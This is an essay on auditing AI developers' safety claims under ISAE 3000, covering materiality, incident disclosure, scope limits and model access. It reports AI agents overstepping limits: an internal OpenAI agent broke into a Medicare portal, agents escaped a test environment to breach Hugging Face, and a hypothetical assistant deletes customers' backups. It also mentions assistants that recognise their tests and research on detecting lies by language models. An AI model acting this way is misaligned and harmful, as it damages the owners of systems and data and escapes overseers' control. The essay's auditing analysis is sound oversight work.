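Not every difference between two test runs is a misstatement. An AI assistant can answer the same request differently each time, so its measured refusal rate will vary a little. According to the IAASB, a figure with this inherent uncertainty can be accurate enough if it is as precise as the criteria require and the company discloses the uncertainty. This does not extend to uncertainty that comes from applying the criteria improperly. The board gives the example of a company that uses average distances for long and short flights when the criteria call for the actual distances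 that employees flew. An AI developer that estimated its Korean refusal rate from tests in English would be making the same kind of mistake.

### One failure is missing from the list

In claim (b), the developer states that it has disclosed all known serious failure modes. Suppose the published list has 40 entries, all of them about wrong or harmful answers. In the incident log the auditor finds two more failures that the developer itself graded as serious:

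- The assistant sometimes deletes a customer's backups when someone asks it to free up storage space. This happened in three of 60,000 sessions.
- The assistant sometimes misquotes payment terms when it summarises a contract. This happened in about one summary in 200.

The second failure is about 100 times as common, but the first is much more likely to justify an adverse conclusion. Even a narrow omission is pervasive if the missing disclosure is fundamental to users' understanding of the statement. ISAE 3000 has no test for "fundamental", but these four factors seem the most useful for AI failures.

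| Factor | Deleted backups | Misquoted payment terms |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A customer could lose years of records | A customer could pay late or pay the wrong amount |
| Reversibility | Nobody can restore the files | Staff can check the contract and correct the payment |
| Who is exposed | Customers who connect their storage, and other people whose records they keep | Mostly the customer's own staff |
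| Whether the developer knew | An engineer had warned the product manager twice | The log entry had reached nobody outside the support team |

The IAASB similarly notes that users may tolerate less error in information about food or drug safety than in information about recycling harmless waste, because the consequences for health are worse. It also warns against relying on the size of a penalty to judge severity. People who live near a site where a company dumped hazardous waste may care far more about their health than about the fine.

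The number of people exposed is a weaker guide to materiality. The board gives the example of a small community whose water supply a company has contaminated with radioactive waste. Some groups of users also tolerate less error than others. If the criteria require the developer to consider those groups separately, the auditor may need to set materiality for the least tolerant group. In the case of the deleted backups, that group might be hospitals or law firms.

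For AI systems that can act as well as answer, reversibility should be added to the qualitative factors that the IAASB lists. A person can often catch a bad answer before it does any harm, but can't do the same once an assistant has deleted files.

Under the criteria, a failure is "known" if it is in the developer's records, so omitting it makes claim (b) false even if nobody meant to hide it. But the omission is more likely to be material if it was intentional, or if the developer is reluctant to correct it for reasons other than thinking it immaterial. The board also warns that the risk of fraud rises when a company is under pressure to meet goals it has announced publicly, as AI developers with a release date often are.

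Deliberate concealment also weakens the auditor's other evidence. If the engineer's warnings show that the developer's written confirmation to the auditor was untrue, paragraph 60 requires the auditor to reconsider the integrity of whoever gave the confirmation and the reliability of the evidence in general. Much of the evidence for claim (b) comes from the developer's logs, and an auditor who no longer trusts the people who keep them may be unable to establish that only two failures are missing.

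### When a missing failure is fundamental

These factors mainly establish that an omission is material. To decide whether it is also pervasive, the auditor could ask how the omitted failure would change a reader's understanding of the 40 published entries. A customer reading those entries would infer that the worst the assistant can do is give a bad answer, and might connect it to the company's files. The deleted backups show that this inference is wrong, while the misquoted payment terms only add another kind of bad answer to the list. The auditor could reasonably qualify the conclusion if the payment terms were the only omission, and give an adverse conclusion if the developer had left out the deleted backups.

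There is a good argument against being so strict. The auditor has to describe the missing failure in the report, so anyone who reads both documents will have the complete list, and an "except for" conclusion would seem to be enough. Also, if auditors called every serious omission fundamental, they could never give a qualified conclusion on a list of serious failures.

This argument works best when the omission was an honest mistake and the auditor has searched the rest of the records thoroughly. It is less convincing when the developer deliberately left out the most important entry. Customers rely on the list mainly because it is supposed to be complete, and after such an omission they would have little reason to believe that nothing else is missing. Many customers will also see only the published list and the word "qualified" in a sales presentation.

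The auditor may also discover a serious failure that appears nowhere in the developer's records. This does not make claim (b) false, because the developer did not know of the failure at the statement's date. The conclusion on claim (b) can therefore stay clean, which might surprise a customer. The auditor should tell the developer about the failure and consider whether it affects another claim, such as the refusal rates. The criteria could be extended to failures the developer "should have found with reasonable testing", but they would then have to define reasonable testing.

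### Vague and flattering descriptions

A developer can list a failure and still misstate it. "File management may occasionally behave unexpectedly" discloses a failure, but no customer would understand from it that the system had deleted backups. The IAASB's forms of misstatement include ambiguous wording, vague terms for something the company could state precisely, and giving a matter less prominence than the evidence warrants.

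Misleading sentences like these can't be added up the way errors in refusal counts can. The board suggests listing them, grouping those on related subjects and checking whether they err in the same direction. Suppose the developer has softened the wording of six entries, and no single change would influence a customer's decision. If all six make the assistant look safer than it is, together they may mislead customers about the product. If the six erred in different directions, careless writing would be a more likely explanation.

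### If the developer corrects the statement before the report

A developer can avoid a modified conclusion by correcting its statement before the auditor signs, which here means adding the two missing failures to the list.

Repairing the assistant does not correct the statement. If the developer releases a new version that no longer deletes backups, the old list still omits a failure of the old version. The developer needs to add the entry, perhaps with a note about the repair, or issue a new statement about the new version. The auditor would have to test that version as well, because a change that stops one failure can cause another.

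The report does not have to mention misstatements that the developer has corrected. Customers may therefore never learn that the developer disclosed the deleted backups only after the auditor had found them. An auditor can include this among the findings in a longer report, which would help customers because they have to rely on the same developer to report failures after the auditor has left.

### If the developer discloses the failure itself

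If the developer simply reports 71% for Vietnamese, there is no misstatement. The position changes if the criteria themselves require 98% in every language, for instance because a regulator has set that minimum. The developer's statement might then be "The assistant meets the minimum in 11 languages. In Vietnamese it refuses about 71% of prohibited requests and does not meet the minimum." This is accurate, but the assistant still fails the criteria. Paragraph 77 covers this situation and gives two possible results:

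- Normally, the auditor gives a qualified or adverse conclusion about the assistant itself, such as "except for Vietnamese, the assistant meets the minimum".
- If the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the developer's statement, the auditor gives a clean conclusion and adds an Emphasis of Matter paragraph that refers to the failure.

The same assistant, with the same known failure, can therefore receive a qualified conclusion or a clean one, depending on what the developer and auditor agreed at the start. A developer that expects to miss the minimum has a reason to ask for a conclusion on its statement, so a regulator that wants to know whether assistants meet its minimum should ask for a conclusion on the assistant itself.

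Paragraph 77 applies only if the developer has identified the failure and described it properly. A statement such as "Performance may be lower in some languages" would not be enough.

### If the failure comes to light after the report

Paragraph 61 requires the auditor to consider events up to the date of the report. The auditor has no duty to keep testing after that date, but must respond appropriately if they learn of a fact that might have led them to amend the report had they known it at the time.

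Suppose the auditor gives a clean conclusion in November and a newspaper reveals the deleted backups in January. What the auditor should do depends on the history of the failure:

- If the failure was in the developer's records in November, claim (b) was false, and the auditor might have modified the conclusion. The auditor has to respond.
- If the failure existed in November but nobody had recorded it, claim (b) was true. The auditor still needs to check whether the failure affects another claim.
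- If an update in December caused the failure, the November report was correct, though customers may wrongly assume that it covers the updated assistant.

The standard describes an appropriate response only briefly. According to the edition from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the auditor may need to discuss the matter with the developer or take other suitable action. The standard does not specify when the auditor should withdraw the report, issue a new one or warn users directly, and a duty of confidentiality may restrict what the auditor can tell them. If the product changes every few weeks, the auditor and the developer would benefit from agreeing on these points in the terms of the engagement.

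### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

No assurance report on OpenAI's incident disclosures is known. But in 2026 the company published accounts of misbehavior by its AI agents, and one is a good test of these rules because many of its dates are public.

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental, internal-only model without all the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no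 evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

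| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |

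On 28 September the company apologised in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

If OpenAI had published a statement that it had "disclosed all known serious incidents involving its agents, completely and in good time, to the organisations affected", and had hired an auditor to report on it, the auditor's conclusion would have depended heavily on the date of the statement.

| Date of the imagined statement | Position on the Medicare breach | Likely conclusion |
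|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The breach had happened, but OpenAI had not found it. | Clean, as far as this breach is concerned |
| 31 August | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told the agency. | Adverse |
| 30 September | OpenAI had told the agency and apologised for its response. | Depends on the criteria for "in good time" and on what else OpenAI knew |

As the first row shows, a claim about known incidents can be true simply because the developer hasn't looked for them. OpenAI found this incident only when it reviewed earlier activity after another incident in July. Better criteria would also require the developer to review its agents' activity within a set period, so that a failure to look would itself be a misstatement.

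On 31 August the claim would have been false, and the four factors point towards an adverse conclusion. The agent had run commands on a government server, and OpenAI's own security team had recorded this. The agency could not fix a vulnerability it didn't know about, and other people could have found it too. The breach is less severe because the portal held statistics and not patients' records. But the imagined statement is meant to tell users about incidents like this one, so leaving it out would probably be fundamental to their understanding.

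By 30 September, much would depend on the meaning of "in good time". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, divides them into 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach and another 30 before it told the government. These figures would give different results under different criteria:

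- Under a limit of 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI was almost four weeks late.
- Under a limit of 30 days from discovery, the result could turn on the time zone. The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in Canberra, when it was still 9 September in California.
- Under a rule that the developer must report when its investigation is complete, OpenAI might have been on time. As Bot Mutiny reports, the company had aimed to give agencies a detailed account at that point, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

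"In good time" is too vague to be a suitable criterion unless the claim sets some limit, and the auditor should not accept the claim without one.

OpenAI's admission could also have changed the conclusion. If the imagined statement had properly described the delay, paragraph 77 would have applied. Depending on the terms of the engagement, the auditor could then have given either a qualified or adverse conclusion on how OpenAI handled its incidents, or a clean one on its description of them.

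An auditor would also have had to check what OpenAI disclosed. In its email of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, the company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The later account that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the email was inaccurate on this point even after a month of investigation, and it would have been a poor basis for claiming complete disclosure. A short deadline for a first notice, followed by a duty to correct it, might have served the agency better.

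The number of affected organisations also changed. OpenAI's account of 28 September covered four Australian bodies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had given notice of a sixth government site by 10 October. A statement of 30 September covering "all known incidents" would have been false if the additional sites were already in OpenAI's records, and true if the company found them later. If the statement was false, paragraph 61 would have required the auditor to respond once they learned that it was.

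Australia may eventually supply a better criterion. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If such a requirement became law, an auditor could presume the time limit was a suitable criterion, but so far the government has agreed only to consider it.

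## When the developer withholds weights, data or records

In the examples so far, the auditor could run tests and read the developer's logs. When the auditor can't get evidence that somebody could have supplied, there is a scope limitation, and the choice is between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer. (Evidence that nobody can yet produce is a separate problem.)

### Where scope limitations come from

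Explanatory paragraph A155 of ISAE 3000 gives three sources.

| Source | The standard's example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances beyond the developer's control | Someone accidentally destroyed documents | A storage failure wiped four months of the incident log |
| The nature or timing of the auditor's work | A physical process took place before the engagement | The developer finished training in March and hired the auditor in September, so the auditor could not watch it filter the training data |
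| A limit imposed by the developer, or by whoever measured the system or hired the auditor | A company prevents a procedure that the auditor considers necessary | The developer refuses to let the auditor search the training data |

ISA 705 gives seized records as another example of the first source. An official investigation can also keep an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

The source of the limitation doesn't determine the conclusion. If four months of the incident log are missing, claim (b), that the developer has disclosed all known serious failure modes, is equally doubtful whether a disk failed or an engineer deleted the files. But a refusal can affect how far the auditor trusts the developer's other evidence, and under ISA 705 it may change the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. The auditor should also check whether a loss reported as accidental really was, especially if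 it happened a week after the engagement began. Some losses are neither accidents nor refusals, as when a developer routinely deletes test results after 30 days under a policy it may have chosen with no particular auditor in mind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, calls for auditors to make "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cites ISA 705 as a precedent. But the remedies in ISA 705 for a refusal are a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal. Under ISAE 3000, a refusal can itself count as evidence, but the auditor can reach an adverse conclusion only if they find that the statement is materially wrong. A refusal to open training data rarely shows by itself whether the developer is hiding leaked test questions or protecting data it has licensed from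 publishers.

### When another procedure will do

Under paragraph A156, a developer's refusal to allow a procedure is not a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough good evidence another way. Customers' complaints, engineers' emails and backups may together supply the evidence missing from a lost incident log. Dated records may show which files the developer used in a training run that is already over.

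The auditor could use dates to verify claim (c), that the developer's test questions were not in the training data, without searching the data. If the developer wrote the questions after the last training run ended, they can't have been in the data. The auditor would need reliable proof of both dates and would have to check the claim again after any later training.

Substitute evidence has to be good enough, and more of it may not make up for poor quality. According to ISAE 3000, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is documented rather than remembered. For example, if a developer withholds the output of its data filter, the recollections of ten engineers who filtered the data are a poor substitute.

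Compact recommends two ways to audit a system whose inner workings the auditor can't see: reviewing how the company develops, governs and monitors the system, and testing its outputs. The article presents KPMG's general audit approach, and KPMG sells such work, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Output tests are direct evidence for the refusal rates in claim (a). For claim (c), a review of procedures would show that the developer had a filter, but not that the filter caught translated questions.

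### Can more queries replace access?

A developer that won't reveal a model's internals may offer the auditor unlimited queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that how well queries substituted for access depended heavily on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many queries each one got, how large it was, and how much of the audited model it could see.

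The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Across 1,650 small models, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the quantity is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. A refusal rate is also an average of outputs, so queries should adequately substitute for access there too.

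In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries. The auditor did better only with access to the model's raw scores and internal layers. These were simple models with five inputs, so the result may not carry over to an AI assistant, but it points to a risk in testing only through an interface that the developer controls. One precaution would be to buy an ordinary customer account and compare its answers with those from the developer's interface.

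The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers. With access to one layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the detectors had not seen in training, so getting the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor will have enough evidence.

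### Matching access to claims

Auditors usually distinguish three types of model access. Black-box access lets them send queries and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access includes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while producing a reply.

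Terms such as "white-box access" are too loose for a contract. Brundage and colleagues include the training data in their glossary definition of white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat training data separately, as information about the model. A developer could promise white-box access in good faith and still be surprised when the auditor asks for the data, so the engagement letter should list exactly what the auditor will get.

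| Claim | Access the auditor needs | Access that helps little |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Refusal rates | Many queries to the version on sale, and the developer's grading records | Weights |
| (b) Known failure modes | Incident log, internal test reports, complaints and staff | Weights. They may help the auditor find failures, but not establish what the developer knew |
| (c) Test questions | Training data, and records showing which data the developer used | Queries |
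| A further claim that the assistant never knowingly gives false answers | Queries and activations | Training data |

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, limited internal documents, written statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice |
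| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, subsets of training data, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

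They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested in it.

The lowest AAL is called "limited assurance", but it isn't the same as limited assurance under ISAE 3000. An AAL describes a whole engagement, whereas ISAE 3000 requires enough evidence for each conclusion. For claim (c), an auditor at AAL-2 sees only subsets of the training data. If the test questions leaked through a single web page, a random 10% sample of the data would miss that page 90% of the time. Even if 10 copies of the page were scattered through the data, the sample would miss them all about 35% of the time. The auditor needs to search all the data,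 which requires AAL-3 access but not the rest of a multiyear engagement.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

The conclusion on claim (c) depends on what the developer allows. The table assumes reasonable assurance, one conclusion on the whole statement, and no problems with claims (a) and (b).

| What the developer allows | If the auditor finds no leak |
|---|---|
| Full access to the training data | Clean |
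| A search on the developer's premises | Clean, if the auditor controls the search |
| Statistical tests on the assistant, but no data | Usually qualified |
| Neither data nor tests | Usually disclaimed |

Even with full access to the data, the auditor needs more than a simple text search, because the criteria cover questions that appear in close paraphrase or translation as well as word for word. The auditor also has to establish that the data are complete, since a perfect search of 14 datasets proves little if the developer trained on 15. The auditor could compare the files with the training logs and check that the total amount of text matches. If the search finds several hundred questions, the problem is now a misstatement rather than missing evidence.

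In an on-site search, the developer keeps the data on its own machines and shows the auditor only the passages that match. The main danger is that the search misses relevant passages. The auditor could test for this by hiding 60 reworded and translated test questions in a copy of the data. If the search finds all 60, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of similar passages. If the search passes this test and there is proof that the data are complete, it can support the same conclusion as full access.

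An auditor relying on statistical tests alone might write 12,000 new requests of the same kind and difficulty and compare the results with those for the original questions. If the assistant refuses 98.8% of both sets, that doesn't prove claim (c). With sets of this size, the rates would have to differ by about 0.28 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Thirty leaked questions, spread across the 12 languages, could raise the overall rate by at most 0.25 points, so the test could miss them. Claim (c) would also be false if questions had leaked without affecting the assistant's behaviour.

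The new requests are still valuable, because they limit the possible damage. If the assistant also does well on them in every language, leaks can't have raised the refusal rates by much. The doubt is then confined to claim (c), so a qualified conclusion is enough:

> *Basis for qualified conclusion*
>
> The developer states that its 12,000 test questions were not in the assistant's training data. It did not let us search the data, because its contracts with publishers prohibit outside access. We sent the assistant 12,000 new requests, and it refused them about as often as the original ones. This suggests that any test questions in the training data had little effect on the refusal rates, but we could not determine whether there were any.
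>
> *Qualified conclusion*
>
> In our opinion, except for the possible effect of the matter described under "Basis for qualified conclusion", the developer's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects.

Statistical tests are better at revealing a leak than at ruling one out. If the assistant can complete long, unpublished questions word for word, the auditor may have enough evidence to conclude that claim (c) is false. A lower refusal rate on the new requests would be weaker evidence of a leak, because the new requests may be harder.

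If the developer withholds access and also forbids new tests, the auditor has little more than the developer's word. Leaked questions could have raised all 12 refusal rates, and the auditor cannot tell by how much. The auditor should disclaim a conclusion unless dated records or other evidence can replace what is missing.

### If the auditor knows about the limit in advance

The auditor can accept the engagement only if they expect to be able to get the necessary evidence. Paragraph A54 suggests asking the developer to acknowledge that it must provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything further the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to its staff. For an AI system, it would also help to agree on the model version, the number of queries and the datasets.

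Paragraph 26 applies when a client wants the terms of the engagement to limit the auditor's work. If the auditor believes the limit will result in a disclaimer, they must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A developer therefore can't properly hire an auditor, forbid both the data search and the new tests, and then publish a report that lists weeks of work and ends in a disclaimer.

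This rule doesn't cover a limit that would lead only to a qualified conclusion. For example, the developer might rule out the data search but allow new requests, and the auditor could still accept the engagement if it has a rational purpose. It would usually be better for the developer to drop claim (c), so that customers don't read a claim that the developer won't let anyone check. The auditor would then need to consider whether the shorter statement still meets customers' needs.

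The developer might also suggest limited assurance. That can be legitimate if the parties agree on it from the start and the auditor can still obtain a meaningful level of assurance, for example by examining the filter and searching for a few hundred of the questions. Under paragraph A59, being unable to get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to change to limited assurance later.

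### If the developer imposes the limit later

If the engagement letter provides for an on-site search and the developer's lawyers forbid it six weeks later, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or, where the law allows, withdraw under paragraph 66. Under paragraph A157, withdrawal may be appropriate when the developer imposes a further limit during a limited assurance engagement.

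ISAE 3000 doesn't specify what to try first. ISA 705 has a clearer procedure for company accounts, which an auditor of an AI system could follow:

1. Ask management to remove the limit.
2. If it refuses, inform the people who oversee management, usually the board, and look for alternative procedures.
3. If there is still not enough evidence and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
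4. If the possible effects are pervasive, withdraw where this is practicable and lawful. Otherwise, disclaim an opinion.

The second step could resolve many disputes over AI systems, because a legal department that considers only the risk of a leak may refuse a search that the board would approve to avoid a modified report.

The preference for withdrawal in the fourth step is less suitable for AI. A company that must publish audited accounts has to explain what happened to its auditor, but an AI developer that commissioned a report voluntarily may have no such obligation, and customers may never learn that an auditor started work and left. A disclaimer at least records the refusal, though the developer may decide not to publish the report.

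ISA 705 partly deals with this problem. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements that would have led to a modified opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may complete what they can, disclaim an opinion and explain the limit on their work before leaving. Sometimes the auditor must also inform a regulator or the owners. ISAE 3000 mentions laws, mainly in the public sector, that require an auditor to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if someone tries to limit the work. A law that made AI audits compulsory could include a similar requirement. Until such a law exists, the auditor could ask for a contract term that lets them tell a named regulator that they have withdrawn, and why.

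### Missing or unreliable written confirmations

The auditor must ask the developer to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor may also request specific confirmations, for instance that nobody added the test questions to the training data. These confirmations are necessary, but they can't replace evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to get. If the developer refuses to let the auditor search the training data, a signed letter about that data doesn't make up for the refusal.

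The auditor must also consider whether the person who signs is likely to know the facts. A chief executive probably can't say what is in several trillion words of training text. The head of the data team might be able to, but has more reason to defend the team's work.

Paragraph 60, which requires the auditor to reconsider the developer's other evidence after an untrue confirmation, also applies if the developer won't sign a confirmation at all. The auditor has to discuss the refusal with the developer and decide how it affects the conclusion. A refusal to sign can be more serious than a refusal to open the data, because trade secrets may justify keeping a dataset closed but don't explain why the head of the data team won't confirm that it contains no test questions. The innocent explanation is that the team head doesn't know, in which case the developer had no good basis for claim (c).

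### When a supplier holds the evidence

Many companies that sell or use AI assistants did not train the underlying model. A bank that builds its assistant on another company's model and makes the same three claims can cooperate fully and still be unable to show the auditor the training data. Compact avoids this difficulty in its worked example, where one company both develops and deploys an AI system that assesses loan applications.

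The closest parallel in ISA 705 is the associate from the earlier example, a company that the client doesn't control. The standard doesn't treat the associate's missing financial information as a limit imposed by management. By analogy, the supplier's refusal is no reason to doubt the bank's honesty. But the evidence is still missing, so the auditor has to modify the conclusion if the possible effect is material.

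The bank and its auditor have several options:

- The bank can negotiate a right to evidence when it buys the model. This is realistic for a large bank, but less so for a company with 20 employees.
- The supplier may have an assurance report from its own auditor. The bank's auditor can use that work after evaluating whether it is adequate, including whether the other auditor is competent and independent. The report also needs to cover the same version of the model and the same claim.
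- The bank's auditor can test the finished assistant. This works for claim (a), and it is better evidence than the supplier's own tests, because the bank's instructions and filters can change how the model behaves.
- The bank can replace claim (c) with one it can support, such as "we wrote our test questions after the supplier released this version of the model". The bank would also have to keep the questions out of any later training.

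Claim (b) also needs careful wording. The bank's records can support a claim about "all serious failure modes known to the bank", but "all known serious failure modes" would include any in the supplier's own incident log.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model gives for each word can reveal details of its size and design. Auditors who can examine safety filters learn how to get around them, and those who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. In extreme cases, a malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Privacy law may restrict access to the training data, and export controls may restrict who can see certain information, based on nationality.

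Providing access also takes developers considerable time. Someone has to set up the accounts, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, and the people who know how to do this are often busy preparing the next release.

Most of these concerns are more about how the auditor gets the evidence than whether they can have it. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, a log of everything the auditor opens, document rooms on the developer's premises and escorts for visitors. They note that other industries routinely use such physical safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add "clean teams", small groups who may see confidential material but are kept away from competing work. For claim (c), the auditor needs only the matching passages, so a supervised search would reveal very little about the rest of the data.

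The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, because a stolen copy can't be taken back. Secure enclaves may eventually help. They are protected hardware that lets an auditor run tests without seeing the model directly. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The terms of an on-site review matter as much as the location. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the parties had agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. This was not an engagement under ISAE 3000. If it had been, an auditor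 who needed to query that model would have faced a scope limitation unless other evidence was good enough, and OpenAI could not have redacted the description of the problem that a modified report must contain.

The conclusion stays modified even when the developer has a good reason for secrecy, because the evidence is still missing. ISAE 3000 has no exception for trade secrets or security. If the auditor can't determine whether the test questions leaked, customers know no more when the reason is good than when it is bad. The report can give the reason so that readers don't mistake a justified refusal for obstruction.

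### Reports that rate access

Some report formats treat inadequate access as a result in its own right. The DSSG template has a four-point scale, which the reviewer applies to the AI system overall and to each of five stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring the system in use:

1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation
2. Adequate access, but failure to meet baseline industry expectations
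3. Adequate access and baseline compliance, but no evidence of best practice
4. Adequate access and compliance with best practice

On this scale, a developer gains nothing by hiding poor results, because refusing access earns a 1 and bad practice earns a 2. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, a developer may well prefer a disclaimer to an adverse conclusion. The separate ratings also show where evidence is missing. A developer that withheld only its training data might get a 1 for data collection and a 4 for testing.

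But the scale gives the same score to a system that failed and one the reviewer couldn't assess. A careful company that lost its records in a fire would rank below a careless one that shared its records. A reader who sees only "1 out of 4" would probably assume that the system is bad, even when the reviewer has no view on it. The template also has no rule for combining the stages, so it's unclear whether a single 1 should lower the overall rating. ISAE 3000 handles both problems better, because a disclaimer isn't a grade and the auditor can use the test of pervasiveness to decide how far one gap affects the whole.

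The AALs handle limited access differently. An auditor who can query the model and has a few internal documents and the developer's written statements can work at AAL-1 and report finding no evidence of a particular danger in a few weeks of testing. That report is useful if the level appears next to the finding and readers understand what the level means. But a developer that refuses access to its training data could receive a favourable report at a low level, whereas an auditor engaged to give reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 would have to modify the conclusion.

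## When the available tests cannot support a conclusion

A developer can give the auditor access to its weights, training data and logs and still make a claim that nobody knows how to check. In that case the available tests are too weak to verify the claim, even though the developer isn't withholding evidence.

Suppose the developer repairs the assistant that deleted customers' backups, releases a new version and adds a fourth claim to its statement:

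- (d) in customers' use, the assistant deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions.

The auditor's response depends on what is wrong.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable criteria | "Permission" has no definition | Refuse the engagement until the developer supplies one |
| Evidence that falls short of the claim | The assistant deleted nothing in 10,000 test sessions, which is too few for claim (d) | Test more, or modify the conclusion |
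| Inherent limitation | A later update may change how the assistant handles files | Describe it and leave the conclusion clean |

### Unsuitable criteria

Under paragraph 24 of ISAE 3000, an auditor can accept an engagement only if they expect the criteria to be suitable and expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. Paragraph 41 requires the auditor to determine whether the criteria are suitable. If "permission" has no definition, one auditor might treat a request to "free up some space" as permission to delete old backups, and another might not. They could watch the same session and disagree about whether the assistant had failed, and more testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The auditor should turn down the work if the developer won't define the term. If a law requires the engagement, the auditor can go ahead but can't state that the report complies with ISAE 3000.

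Sometimes the problem appears only after testing has started. Under paragraph 43, the auditor must then consider withdrawing, if the law allows it. An auditor who continues must give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. An adverse conclusion seems right if the criteria make the statement misleading, for example by counting only the deletions that customers complained about. If the criteria are so vague that nobody can tell whether the claim is true, a disclaimer fits better.

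Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can give consistent scores that may not show how a system will behave in use. Suppose the developer replaces claim (d) with "the assistant scores at least 95% on a benchmark of 400 file-handling questions". This criterion is reliable, because different auditors would get nearly the same score. But customers want to know what will happen to their files, and a high score might show only that the assistant can pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test.

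The same score is therefore weak evidence for claim (d) but excellent evidence for the new claim, though the new claim is of little use to customers. An auditor who accepted the new claim without asking whether the benchmark was relevant would let the developer turn a likely disclaimer into a clean conclusion.

### Evidence that falls short of the claim

Even if the criteria are suitable, paragraph 64 requires the auditor to judge whether there is enough good evidence. Explanatory paragraph A152 covers planned procedures that produce less evidence than the auditor expected. The auditor may extend the work or try other procedures. If neither is practicable, they can't form a conclusion, even if they have seen no sign of a misstatement.

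Paragraph 66 treats a lack of adequate tests as a scope limitation, even if nobody has invented the right one. An auditor who knows from the start that no test can support the claim should refuse the engagement under paragraph 24. Disclaimers for this reason should therefore be fairly rare and come from something the auditor learned during the work, such as that the assistant recognises the tests.

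It's worth looking hard for other procedures first. For example, if software outside the model blocks every deletion until the user clicks a button, the auditor can examine that software and try to bypass it. Claim (d) then depends mainly on an ordinary computer control, so the auditor needs much less evidence about how the model behaves.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

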